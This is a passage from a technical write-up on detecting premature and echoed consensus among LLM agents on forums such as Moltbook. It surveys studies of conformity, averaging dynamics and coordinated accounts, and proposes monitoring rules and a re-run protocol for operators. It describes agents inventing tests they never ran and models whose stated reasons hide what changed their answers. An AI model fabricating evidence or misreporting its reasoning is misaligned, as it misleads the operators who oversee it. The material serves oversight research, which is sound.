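Timestamps help with the third step because a reply can't be based on a message posted after it, but they don't show which earlier messages the replying agent had read. A bare "confirmed" should be labeled "nothing stated" instead of "echo", since the agent may have run a test without reporting it.

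Suppose the third and seventh replies in the thread about the software library report the two tests on the shared image, and the agents who wrote the nine echoes state what they based them on.

| After reply | For | Against | Stance entropy (bits) | Sources, if both testers name the image | Sources, if neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
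| 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 11 | 1 | 0.41 | 2 | 3 |

Entropy is useless as an alarm here. It is zero until the twelfth agent disagrees, so a rule triggered by a fall in entropy would never fire. Entropy works better in threads where agents start out divided and some post again with a new stance.

A rule based on sources can catch this thread. Suppose the operator flags any thread with five agreeing replies in a row that add no new source. If both testers name their machine image, the eighth reply triggers the flag. If neither does, the seventh reply looks like a new source, and the rule misses the thread because only four agreeing replies follow. The choice of five is arbitrary, and a threshold of four would have caught the thread either way.

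The number of sources is a much better estimate of the effective number of checks than the number of replies is, but it's still rough, because agents that test on separate systems may run on the same model.

### What "too fast" is measured against

Speed needs no labelling of sources, which makes it look like an easier signal, but quick agreement is suspicious only if it is quicker than ordinary reading and replying would produce. The usual way to estimate that baseline speed is with an averaging model.

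In the model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent holds an opinion expressed as a number. In every round, it replaces that number with a weighted average of its own opinion and the opinions it reads. The weights form a matrix, and any disagreement in the group is a mixture of patterns, each of which shrinks by its own factor every round. Those factors are the matrix's eigenvalues. The largest is 1 and belongs to full agreement, which doesn't shrink. The second-largest in absolute size, |λ₂|, belongs to the disagreement that fades most slowly, so it sets the pace for the whole group. The number of rounds it takes for disagreement to halve is about

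ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

In this example, 20 agents each give 60% of the weight to their own opinion and divide the rest equally among the others they read. If everyone reads everyone, |λ₂| is about 0.58 and disagreement halves in 1.3 rounds. If the agents sit in a ring and each reads only its two neighbours, |λ₂| is 0.98 and disagreement takes 35 rounds to halve. If each agent instead gives all 20 opinions equal weight, |λ₂| is 0 and the group agrees after one round.

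A thread that everyone reads therefore reaches agreement near the fast end of the range even when nothing is wrong. The model doesn't include evidence, so it predicts the same speed whether a claim is true, false or a matter of taste. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, makes the related point that agents who only persuade one another become more confident without gaining evidence.

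Averaging ends in agreement only if influence can pass from any agent to any other and the group doesn't fall into a repeating cycle, according to *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a survey of such models. For example, two agents that each adopt the other's last opinion will swap opinions forever.

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, ICASSP 2026) tested the model on real language-model agents. Groups of 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash debated subjects such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. Each agent started for, against or neutral, and read messages only from the agents it was linked to. A second language model scored the opinion in every message.

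Across 110 debates, the time it took for disagreement to halve closely followed the theory's formula. In debates about Bitcoin, the standard deviation of opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An averaging model predicts that a group will settle on a weighted average of its starting opinions, with more weight on well-connected agents. When Yazici and colleagues sorted the model's predictions into for, neutral or against, the predictions were right 32% of the time, about the same as guessing. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin could still end up against it, and groups discussing veganism leaned towards it whatever their starting opinions.

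Even the match in speed should be read with caution, because the prompts told each agent what percentage of weight to give its own opinion, so the result partly shows that the agents followed instructions. Without those percentages, which no forum gives its agents, the final opinions were about twice as far apart (a standard deviation of 0.165 instead of 0.083). *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) derives similar speeds for fully connected groups and for groups with one central agent, but warns that fixed weights leave out the extra influence of long or forceful messages.

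Other experiments suggest that agreement has no single normal speed. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) restricted who could meet whom in the word-matching game that Flint and colleagues had simulated. With QwQ-32B agents, cutting each agent's contacts from everyone to four slowed agreement by a factor of 1.3 for one pair of words and 12.2 for another. With 16 contacts, no pair was more than 1.8 times slower than in the fully connected group, so a thread may behave much the same whether agents read a small part of it or all of it. GPT-4o and Phi-4 also agreed fastest when fully connected, but Llama 3.1 showed the reverse for three word pairs.

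*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) seems to contradict all this. It measured how eight small open models revise a stated probability after hearing another agent's. In groups of 12, the gap between the two most extreme agents widened in 5.9% to 25.6% of rounds, depending on the model, which could not happen if agents were averaging their probabilities. In simulations of 10,000 agents, the network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the group's final average.

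But that result concerns where groups end up, while |λ₂| describes how fast they get there. Dhayalkar agrees with Yazici and colleagues that the model's own leanings affect the outcome more than the starting opinions or the network do. In the simulations, groups running on Qwen2.5-7B settled on false claims in 83% of runs. A thread can therefore converge on a false claim at a normal speed.

For a real forum, past threads are a better baseline than the formula. An operator could take old threads whose claims someone later checked, group them by number of readers, and record how many rounds each took to reach 90% agreement. A round is the time it takes for every participant to have a chance to read and reply, which is half an hour on a 30-minute heartbeat. Rounds are a fairer unit than minutes because faster software speeds up agreement of every kind.

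The speed of agreement is most informative when the agents supposedly could not read one another. If they agree at once, they share a source or a build, the question was easy, or they have a channel the operator doesn't know about. Speed is of little use in the library thread, because there was no convergence to measure.

### Measuring what a comment adds

A program can also estimate how much new material each comment contains, without judging anyone's stance. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) applied several such measures to about 800,000 posts and 3.5 million comments from Moltbook's first three weeks.

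The study's first measure is novelty, the share of a comment's words that don't appear in any earlier comment in the thread. Across 20,000 posts, novelty averaged 82% for the second comment, 45% for the tenth, 32% for the fifteenth and 10% for the thirtieth. A second version of the measure is how much the compressed text of the thread grows when the comment is added. This growth fell in much the same way over the course of a thread.

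Shekkizhar and Earle overstate the repetition when they conclude that, by the fifteenth comment, about two thirds of each new comment has already been said. Their novelty formula counts every word, and after fourteen comments most common English words have appeared whatever the comments are about. Novelty would fall even in a thread assembled from comments on thirty unrelated posts, and comparing real threads with threads like that would show how much of the fall is real repetition. Some of the fall also comes from accounts repeating themselves, since about a fifth of the agents that commented on a post did so more than once, and one agent left 1,002 comments on a single post.

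Their other measure, specificity, does have a baseline. It ignores common words such as "the" and divides the number of different words the comment and the post share by the number of different words in the two combined. It then subtracts the comment's average ratio with ten random posts. If the post reads "The new version of the library corrupts dates" and the comment reads "Confirmed, the library corrupts dates", the two share three words out of six, a ratio of 0.5. If the average for the random posts were 0.01, the specificity would be 0.49.

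In a sample of about 50,000 comments, 65% shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their post. More than half (56%) shared no words with it except common ones, and the rest of the 65% presumably overlapped with it no more than with a random post. A comment can discuss a subject in different words, so the researchers also compared meanings with embeddings. Of the comments with no shared words, only 29% were noticeably closer in meaning to their own post than to others.

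It would be easy to read the 65% as a measure of empty agreement, but most of these comments don't seem to agree with anything. A language model sorted 2,000 comments into types and labelled 28% spam, 22% off topic and 17% self-promotion. Only 8% were generic approval such as "Great insight!" These shares describe a sample with fixed quotas for high and low specificity, not Moltbook as a whole. A second model chose the same type for 66.5% of the comments it checked, a kappa of 0.56. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

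Neither measure can replace source tracing. The echo in the example above scores high on specificity because it repeats the post. If the twelfth agent writes "Works fine on Debian", the comment scores zero on specificity, although it is the most useful evidence in the thread. The first comment always scores 100% on novelty, even if it copies the post word for word. Both measures take little enough computation to run on millions of comments, so their best use is to choose which long threads to examine more closely.

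### Forms of premature consensus

Researchers have also tried to label premature consensus directly, by reading what the agents said. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of mostly three to seven agents working on 7,300 tasks in subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming. In most debates, the agents first answered alone, then read one another's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and revised their own answers for up to five rounds.

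The taxonomy comes from the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. A language model summarised each debate and proposed labels, which the researchers grouped and cleaned up with help from other models. Premature consensus appeared in 1,913 of the debates (59.6%). It has four forms, and a debate can show more than one.

| Form | Failed debates | What it would look like in the library thread |
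|---|---|---|
| Agents agree because others agree | 1,053 | Replies say "confirmed" and cite earlier replies |
| An early answer fixes the group's course | 571 | Every reply traces back to the opening post |
| The group stops while evidence is missing | 367 | Nobody runs the old version on the shared image |
| Agreement hides an unresolved conflict | 153 | A summary reports the bug as confirmed and omits the twelfth reply |

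Source tracing works well for detecting the first two forms. To detect the third, the operator has to know which checks the claim needed. To detect the fourth, the operator needs a list of unanswered objections, which is worth keeping beside the source count.

Three people independently labelled 200 of the failed debates. Their labels overlapped by 73% on average for the detailed categories and 82% for the broad ones. The automatic labels matched the final human labels fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.91. F1 combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. These scores pool many kinds of failure, so they don't show how reliably anyone can tell the four forms apart. Asking language models to label whole debates in one step worked much worse than the staged procedure.

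The best figure for premature consensus comes from a smaller set of 304 debates, which a model labelled twice without seeing whether the answers were right. The two runs agreed on 81.2% of the debates (kappa 0.62). Because both runs used nearly the same instructions, this agreement measures the model's consistency, not its accuracy.

The study gives conflicting evidence on whether premature consensus predicts a wrong answer. In one comparison, the label appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, but only the labelling of the failed debates began with a prompt that assumed something had gone wrong. In the set of 304, where the labelling model was not given the outcome, the label was split almost evenly between right and wrong answers.

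Part of the 71-to-20 gap is therefore probably due to hindsight. Some of it may also come from the design of the smaller set, which pairs a right and a wrong debate on the same question. This removes the effect of hard questions, which could produce both hasty agreement and wrong answers. The label describes how a group reached its answer, so an operator who sees it should ask for another check before reversing the conclusion.

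Agents' own confidence does not reliably show whether a group has agreed on a wrong answer. During a debate, it rose by 10.5 points to 89 out of 100 in groups that ended up wrong, and by 5.5 points to 93 in groups that ended up right.

Pitre and colleagues also built a program to predict, after each round, whether premature consensus would begin in the next. It used 40 quantities drawn from the agents' answers, including the majority's share, the number of distinct answers, the entropy and the stated confidence, but not the text of the messages. It caught 69% of the debates in which premature consensus occurred, and 60% of the debates it flagged were real cases. A language model that read the messages caught 46%, and 46% of its warnings were right. A simple rule that warned whenever the agents disagreed caught 97%, but it flagged nearly every debate.

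### Several accounts under one controller

These counts are accurate only if each account is a separate participant. If one person runs eight of the accounts in a thread, agreement among those eight is one opinion posted eight times. Where ownership is public, the operator can merge accounts with the same owner before counting. Where it isn't, the usual clue that accounts share an owner is timing.

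*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) searched 30 days of Moltbook data for bursts in which at least five agents commented on or upvoted the same item within ten minutes, and merged overlapping bursts into single episodes. It found 5,479 episodes on posts, averaging nearly nine agents and about four minutes in length.

Most of these episodes need not involve a common controller. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that half of all first comments on Moltbook arrived within 55 seconds, so five unconnected agents could easily comment on the same popular post within ten minutes. Requiring more agents does not always reduce the number of episodes. With a ten-minute window, requiring three agents gave 5,010 episodes, five gave 5,479 and seven gave 2,058. A looser rule can find fewer episodes because it merges neighbouring bursts into one, so the total is not a count of campaigns.

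Flagged posts received about six times as much engagement in their first five days as similar posts from the same community. Much of that difference comes from the selection rule, which picks posts that several agents have just acted on, and those actions count as engagement. Flagged posts also appeared 3.4 times as often in saved copies of the feed, which is more interesting, though good posts would attract both bursts of activity and prominence without any coordination. Mukherjee and colleagues describe coordination as a warning sign, not proof of intent. Their coordination labels rely on Moltbook's spam markings, which no one checked by hand.

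Ownership data can greatly change the results. One X account, belonging to Moltbook's creator, was linked to 2,328 agents in the dataset, and the next largest was linked to four. According to the paper, he made many agents for maintenance and testing. Leaving out activity connected with the platform reduced flagged posts from 5,479 to 2,375.

Repeated overlap across many threads is better evidence than one burst, but it also needs a baseline. Two of the busiest agents, Subtext (2,204 comments) and cybercentry (1,671), commented on 211 of the same posts. If each had commented at random on the dataset's 57,465 posts, at most once per post, they would have overlapped on about 64. If only 40% of posts attract any comments, as Zerhoudi and colleagues found, the expected overlap rises to about 160. The excess is then small enough that similar interests could explain it. Pairs of quiet accounts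 that keep commenting on the same posts would be much more suspicious.

Source tracing offers some protection even when the operator can't identify who controls the accounts. If four of the nine echoes in the library thread came from one person's accounts, merging them would lower the tally in favour from eleven to eight. The number of sources would stay the same, because echoes don't add sources.

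### False alarms on easy questions

Suppose an agent asks which version of the library introduced a certain function, and ten others check the official release notes and give the same answer within a minute. The detection rule flags the thread because all ten agree and rely on one source, but the release notes settle the question and a second source would add almost nothing. The number of sources required should therefore depend on the claim. A rule with one threshold for every thread will keep flagging easy questions like this one.

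Fast agreement can be a good sign. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues collected, groups that agreed in the first round were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for groups that needed more rounds. The groups that agreed in the first round probably had easier questions. Their agents had also answered before seeing one another's answers, so they could not have copied. Ten matching replies in an open thread are less trustworthy, unless the timestamps show that the agents were all writing at once.

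False alarms also make up a larger share of warnings when real cases are rare. Premature consensus occurred in 44% of the debates used to test the early-warning program, and the reported results imply that the program raised a false alarm in about 36% of the others. If only one thread in ten on a forum had the problem, only about one in six of the program's warnings would be correct. That may be acceptable if a warning leads to one more test, but not if it closes the thread.

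### Echoes in new words and invented tests

An echo can pass a novelty check by using different words. "Confirmed", "Same behaviour on my side" and "This matches what others are seeing" share almost no words. Language models paraphrase easily, so agents instructed not to repeat one another may produce a thread with high novelty scores and no new evidence. Embeddings would catch some of these replies, and source tracing catches all of them if they cite their sources.

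Invented evidence is a more serious problem because it defeats source tracing. Suppose three of the nine echoes in the library thread had falsely added "tested on my own system". The number of sources in favour would rise from one to four, the thread could escape the flag, and the false reports would look exactly like the evidence an operator is looking for. Weak, fabricated or unsupported evidence appeared in 567 of the 3,211 failed debates in the taxonomy. That category also includes honest but poor arguments, so the count can't be used to estimate how often agents invent tests.

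Timestamps can help identify some false reports. If a test takes ten minutes and an agent reports its result 40 seconds after the opening post, the agent either ran the test beforehand or did not run it. A real test also usually leaves an error message, a version number or a line of output that another agent can try to reproduce. A language model can invent these details too, but other agents can then check them and may find that they are false.

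The transcript also can't show whether an agent that joined the majority was persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had given in to a unanimous majority. In three of the four models, it found traces of the premise behind some agents' original answers. Finding out what an agent would have said on its own requires running it again without the thread.

The operator of a working forum can at least determine whether an agent ran a test it reported. The software that runs each agent can log the agent's commands, and if no command matches the reported test, the agent made the test up.

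## Testing whether agreement would survive without the thread

A command log shows what an agent did, but neither the log nor the agent's reply shows what the agent would have said in an empty thread.

The reasons an agent gives are poor evidence, because it may settle on an answer before writing them. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) ran debates between three copies of a small open model and forced some agents to answer as soon as they had read the others' messages. Among agents that went on to change their answer, the forced answer already matched the new one 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 35% among agents that changed their answer without seeing any messages.

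To find out what an agent would have said without the thread, an operator can reload the agent's context from before it read the thread, if that context was saved, and ask for an answer. This is possible because the agent's model keeps nothing between sessions, whereas a person can't unread a discussion. The operator can also alter the thread. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) replays decisions from a game with the other player's message removed, replaced by dummy text or presented as the agent's own.

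The test needs more than one replay because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make it always choose its most likely next word. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), which replays days of a social-deduction game from saved checkpoints, includes two unaltered replays for every player and day because ordinary variation could otherwise be mistaken for influence.

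Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo agents national identities and asked for their private opinions before and after a group discussion. After debates, 15.6% of the private opinions matched neither the agent's earlier opinion nor anything anyone had said, so peers can't have supplied them. But the experiment had no group that answered twice without a discussion, so it's unclear how many of the other changes would have happened anyway.

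### Asking the same agents again without peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, added that comparison. Five GPT-4o agents separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions, always starting from its own first answer:

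- No peers: the agent saw its earlier answer and an instruction to reconsider.
- Answers only: it also saw the other four agents' answers.
- Answers with reasons: it also saw their reasoning.

In 37% of the 5,200 agent–question pairs, the agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone. This is answer instability, and peers did not cause it. In the remaining 3,277 pairs, the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone, but in 29.3% of those it switched to a peer's answer when it saw how its peers had answered. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity.

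The control greatly reduces the count. Agents changed their answers in 2,436 pairs after seeing peers' answers, but only 960 of those changes met the strict definition. Of the 960, 349 replaced a wrong answer with the right one, 295 did the reverse, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

In 49% of the stable pairs where the agent started out wrong, none of its four peers had the right answer, so it had no one to learn from. When at least one peer did, agents switched to the right answer 33% of the time, while agents that started out right switched to a wrong one 24% of the time. This comparison adjusts for how many peers shared the agent's original answer.

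Individual agents were more accurate after reading other agents' answers and reasons than after reconsidering alone, but the majority was not. On the questions where agents disagreed, individual accuracy was 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading answers with reasons. Majority accuracy over all 4,900 questions was 77.35% in both cases, up from 76.22% before any reconsideration. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading answers with reasons corrected 107 majority answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens.

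The tie doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm. The agents could influence one another on only about a fifth of the questions, so the 95% interval for the difference, 0.59 points either way, corresponds to nearly 3 points on those questions. The study also provides little evidence about threads in which agents bring in new tests, because all five agents ran on one model and had only their own knowledge to exchange.

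Some of the 29.3% is probably due to chance. An agent that wavers between two answers may keep its first answer in the no-peers run and change it in the next run, whatever its peers say, and its second answer will often match one of theirs. Hao and colleagues ran the no-peers condition only once per pair, so they can't say how many "stable" agents would have changed in a second no-peers run. The test can also miss conformists, because an agent that happens to change its answer when alone isn't counted as one, even if its peers would have changed its answer too.

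A more direct test shows that peers' answers matter. Hao and colleagues took 250 cases where an agent had been wrong and stable, and wrote the four peers' answers themselves. The agent then gave the right answer 5.6% of the time when no peer had it, 14.0% when one did, 61.2% when two did and 89.2% when three did.

The wording of the control also matters. On a harder set of 198 science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. All three conditions in the main experiment used "reconsider", so comparing them is fair, but 37% is not the rate at which agents change their minds if left alone.

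### How much the rates vary between models

Hao and colleagues repeated the main experiment with two newer models. The last two strict conformity rates in this table are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Questions with initial disagreement | Changed with no peers | Strict conformity among stable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,048 | 37% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 12% | 22% |
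| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 74% | 39% |

Qwen3-Plus changed its answer in 74% of pairs when it reconsidered alone but in only 48% when it saw peers' answers, so seeing them apparently made it less likely to change. More than a third of the stable agents still conformed, but someone who subtracted one rate from the other would conclude that Qwen3-Plus agents don't conform.

Other experiments confirm that the rate varies by model. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports how often 23 open models gave in to a unanimous wrong group. On MMLU, an easier relative of MMLU-Pro, the rate ranged from 3.4% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to 83.7% for the much older DeepSeek-V2-Lite. On difficult science questions, the same two models gave in 23.9% and 97.6% of the time. A model that resists the group on easy questions may therefore still follow it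 on hard ones.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model tested conformed to some extent. The models conformed readily when the group's answer was close to their own but hardly at all when it was far away, and ten other participants were often no more persuasive than five. Operators should measure how often the models on their forum conform on the kinds of questions discussed there.

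### Hiding the names is not enough

Hiding who posted each reply may not be enough to prevent conformity. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested this on six open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read six lines that all gave the same wrong answer, and answered again.

| What the model saw before answering again | Right answers it abandoned |
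|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, with no answer | 19.7% |
| The wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The same answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Most of the effect came from the text of the answer, and attributing that text to ordinary people did not increase the effect. These were small models under unusually blunt pressure, and the wrong answer was the one each model already found most plausible. Still, a re-run that removes the posters' names but keeps their verdicts does not remove the thread's influence. When models gave up a right answer, their explanations usually discussed the subject and omitted the repeated lines, which is another reason to distrust the reasons models give.

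Changing only a message's conclusion can also have a large effect. On three sets of questions in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), correcting the conclusion of a peer's wrong message raised the reader's accuracy by 23 to 46 percentage points, while corrupting the conclusion of a right message lowered it by 36 to 72 points. Batra and colleagues found that a peer's reasoning moved agents more than its bare answer did. Both findings can hold because reasoning usually makes clear which answer it supports, even without a stated conclusion.

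An agent's own earlier reply needs the same care. When Batra and colleagues relabeled a peer's message as the agent's own previous answer, the same text became considerably more persuasive. If an agent wrote its reply after reading the thread, leaving that reply in its context reintroduces the thread's influence.

### Coupling gain: how far one answer moves another

The experiments so far test whether an agent changes its answer. When answers are on a numerical scale, experimenters can also measure how far the agent moves. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, calls this the coupling gain. The experimenter shows an agent a neighbour's number, records the agent's new answer, and repeats this with different numbers. The coupling gain is the slope of the agent's answer plotted against the neighbour's. It is 0 if the agent ignores its neighbour and 1 if its answer moves by the same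 amount as the neighbour's.

Yang measured a gain of 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen3.7-Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale from 0 to 100, raising the neighbour's answer from 20 to 80 would therefore raise DeepSeek's answer by about 26 points and Claude's by 9. An impersonal number had nearly the same effect as a neighbour's opinion in the two models where Yang compared them. This fits Hu and Qu's finding that repeated text has an effect even without a speaker.

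### Starting groups from different averages

A group that ends in agreement may have averaged its members' opinions, or the model may have returned to the answer it would have given alone, which Yang calls the model's prior. One run can't distinguish between these explanations, because a group that starts near the prior will end near it either way. The varied-start test runs several groups on the same question, each with a different average opinion at the start, and compares where they end.

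Suppose a model, when asked alone what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, answers 71. One group starts with an average answer of 15 and another with an average of 90.

| How the groups behave | Group starting at 15 ends at | Group starting at 90 ends at | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep their starting average | 15 | 90 | 1 |
| They end halfway between that average and the prior | 43 | 80.5 | 0.5 |
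| They end at the prior | 71 | 71 | 0 |

The slope is the difference between the final averages divided by the difference between the starting averages. In the middle row, that is 37.5 divided by 75. In general, if κ is the weight of the prior in the result, a group that starts at m₀ with a prior of p ends at

(1 − κ)m₀ + κp

and the slope is 1 − κ.

A claim whose prior is in the middle of the scale makes a better test than one whose prior is at the end. If the claim is that the Earth is flat, the prior is near 0, and it is hard to tell whether a group is stuck at the bottom of the scale or moved there because of the prior. With a prior of 71, a group that starts at 15 has to rise to reach it, and a group that starts at 90 has to fall.

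Yang ran the test on three facts, with these slopes:

| Model | Water on the Earth's surface (71%) | Water in the human body (60%) | Oxygen in the air (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

On the first question, Qwen's groups ended at the same place wherever they started, while DeepSeek's and Gemini's stayed at their starting average. The same model can do either, depending on the question. GPT-5.5 and Claude mostly followed their prior on the Earth's water but mostly kept their starting average on the body's water.

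Yang treats a slope near 1 as a sign of averaging, but the slope alone isn't enough. The average also stays the same if every agent ignores the others and repeats its starting number. The agents are averaging only if the spread of opinions also shrinks.

A slope near 0 can also result from drift towards assent. Dhayalkar points out that if each exchange makes a group slightly more likely to agree, the group will end up believing the claim wherever it started. Suppose the average probability that agents give a claim rises by 2 percentage points per round. A group that starts at 80% reaches certainty after 10 rounds and one that starts at 20% after 40, so after round 40 the slope is 0 even if the model alone would reject the claim. Asking the model alone settles which explanation is right. Drift can't explain why some of Yang's groups settled at 71, because it would have carried them on towards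 100.

The test can also miss a tipping point. In the simulations by De Marzo and colleagues, a group could return to its favoured opinion from an even split, but get stuck on the other opinion if it started lopsided towards it. If two groups both start on the same side of the tipping point, they will end in the same place, and it will wrongly appear from the slope that the start never matters. Using three or more starting points, including one lopsided towards each opinion, makes this mistake less likely.

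### Why one neighbour did not predict the group

In Yang's data, ranking models by their coupling gain with a single neighbour did not correctly predict which groups would come closest to agreement. When six agents discussed a question in ordinary sentences, groups running on Claude and GPT-5.5, which had the lowest gains, came close to agreement. Groups running on DeepSeek, which had the highest gain, stayed far apart, as did groups running on Gemini and Qwen.

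The form of the message is part of the reason. When Yang replaced the neighbour's number with a written argument, GPT-5.5's gain rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27. Increasing the number of neighbours from one to five, each giving a number, raised Claude's gain from 0.15 to 0.42 and GPT-5.5's from 0.18 to 0.67.

If agents added up or averaged their neighbours' influence, a model that moves for one neighbour would move at least as far for several who agree. DeepSeek moved for one but hardly at all for a group that argued in text. Yang considers one possible explanation, that some models respond to whether a group agrees, beyond what each member says. The comparison across models can't establish this, because the single neighbour gave a number and the group wrote text, so both the number of neighbours and the format of their messages differed.

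A measurement that matched the real setting predicted agreement better. Yang measured how far an agent's position moves towards that of a group arguing in text, and compared this with how far apart the members of a whole group were after discussion. Across 16 models, the correlation was −0.70, so groups of agents running more responsive models tended to end closer together. Mixtral-8x22B was an exception, because it responded strongly in the measurement but agents running it stayed split in the discussion.

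This is a small preprint by a single author. The groups had six to ten agents and ran for a few rounds, and each slope in the table above comes from only three repetitions, so the exact values may not hold up. The practical advice is safer. An operator who wants to know how agents respond to a thread should show them a thread, since they may respond quite differently to a single number.

### When the model's prior is right

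Yang calls a result an "artifact" when the prior determined it, which makes sense for someone who uses agents to simulate a society. An operator who wants the truth may prefer such a result. Qwen's groups ended at 71, the correct answer, from every start. A DeepSeek group that started at 15 and stayed there showed the behaviour that Yang calls real, but its answer was wrong by 56 points.

But a correct answer from the prior is still not an independent check. Twenty Qwen agents that all say 71 have drawn on the same training, and they would all say 61 if they had learned 61 instead. Looking up a satellite survey would be an independent check.

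Hiding the thread from new agents prevents copying, but it doesn't remove any source or build they share. Suppose an operator hides the library thread from ten new agents, gives them copies of the machine image that the two testers used, and asks them to test the library. If the image has a broken time-zone setting, all ten will see corrupted dates, and the agreement will survive without the thread even though it is wrong.

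If agents that haven't seen the thread disagree with the consensus, the thread changed minds, but possibly because an agent posted a sound proof or a test log. Hao and colleagues found that telling agents to resist their peers suppressed good changes of mind along with bad ones, so an operator shouldn't assume every change is harmful.

### A protocol for a live forum

An operator can apply these controls to a sample of threads as follows.

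1. Choose the threads. Take some that the detection rule flagged and a few that it didn't, at random. Without the unflagged ones, the operator can't tell whether the rule finds threads that are any different from the rest.
2. Write the claim as a neutral question. "Does the new version of the library corrupt dates?" is better than "Agents report that the new version corrupts dates. Is this right?", which gives the verdict away.
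3. Prepare the agents. Use the same model version, instructions and tools as the forum's agents. Block access to the board, and delete saved notes that mention the thread. If the claim needs a test, the agents must be able to run one, because otherwise they can only guess.
4. Ask one set of agents without the thread and another set with it. Keep the rest of the wording identical, as in the prompts that *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) uses: "Give your best, most accurate answer."
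5. Discard runs in which the software failed, so that a missing reply doesn't count as an unchanged opinion. Yang followed this rule.
6. Compare the share of agents in each set that support the consensus, and look at how much the answers vary within each set.

| Without the thread | With the thread | Most likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most agree with the consensus | Most agree | The thread wasn't needed, but the agents may share a source or build | Test with another model and on another system |
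| Most disagree | Most agree | The thread changes the answer, by evidence or by repetition | Show a third set the logs and documents without the verdicts |
| Answers vary from run to run | Most agree | The model has no firm answer of its own | Get a test before relying on the consensus |
| Most disagree | Most disagree | The re-run is missing something that the original agents had | Check their models, notes and instructions |

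Five agents per set are enough to detect only very large effects. Suppose all five agents who see the thread agree with the consensus, but only two of the five who don't see it agree. If the thread made no difference and seven of the ten agents would have agreed anyway, everyone in the first set would still agree about 8% of the time by chance. With ten agents per set and the same proportions, this would happen about 0.5% of the time.

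This protocol tests what agents of a given kind would say. To find out what one particular agent would have said, the operator has to replay that agent from a context saved just before it opened the thread. This is possible on a working forum with good logs. Moltbook doesn't hold the agents' private instructions and notes, so an outside researcher can only use stand-ins.

The varied-start test needs whole groups instead of single answers, so it is impractical to run on every thread. An operator could run it once for each common type of question, with groups that start at 10%, 50% and 90% in favour. The independent world in the song experiment provided a similar comparison for a whole population.

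Running tests takes more resources than reading and writing. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, a single answer took about 700 tokens. If a typical thread adds 1,300 tokens of reading, ten agents without the thread and ten with it use about 27,000 tokens, or 1.6 million a day for 60 threads. If every agent also runs a ten-minute test, the tests add 200 hours of machine time a day.

Running the agents without the thread first saves some machine time. If they agree with the consensus, the operator knows that the agreement didn't need the thread and can skip the second set of runs. If a quarter of the threads need the second set, machine time falls to 125 hours.

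Testing each claim once on an unrelated system would take ten hours for all 60 threads and give better evidence of whether the claims are true. For a claim like the one about the library, that is a better use of the machines than re-runs. Re-runs are worthwhile when no decisive test exists, or when the operator wants to know how strongly the forum's threads influence its agents in general. A few dozen threads a month may be enough to estimate that influence.

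## Changing what agents see and when they may post

Re-running agents without the thread shows afterwards what they would have said if they hadn't read it. A forum can collect those answers from the start by hiding all replies until a deadline. Rules like this change the forum without changing the agents' models. Some rules keep agents' first judgements separate, while others stop agents from crowding into one thread, and these two aims can conflict.

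### Sealed answers

A sealed answer is one that an agent records before it can see anyone else's. A forum could collect them like this:

1. The forum restates the opening post's claim as a neutral question and hides all replies.
2. Each agent submits a verdict (for, against or "not tested"), any test it ran and the system it used.
3. At the deadline, the forum publishes all the answers at once and keeps a permanent copy.
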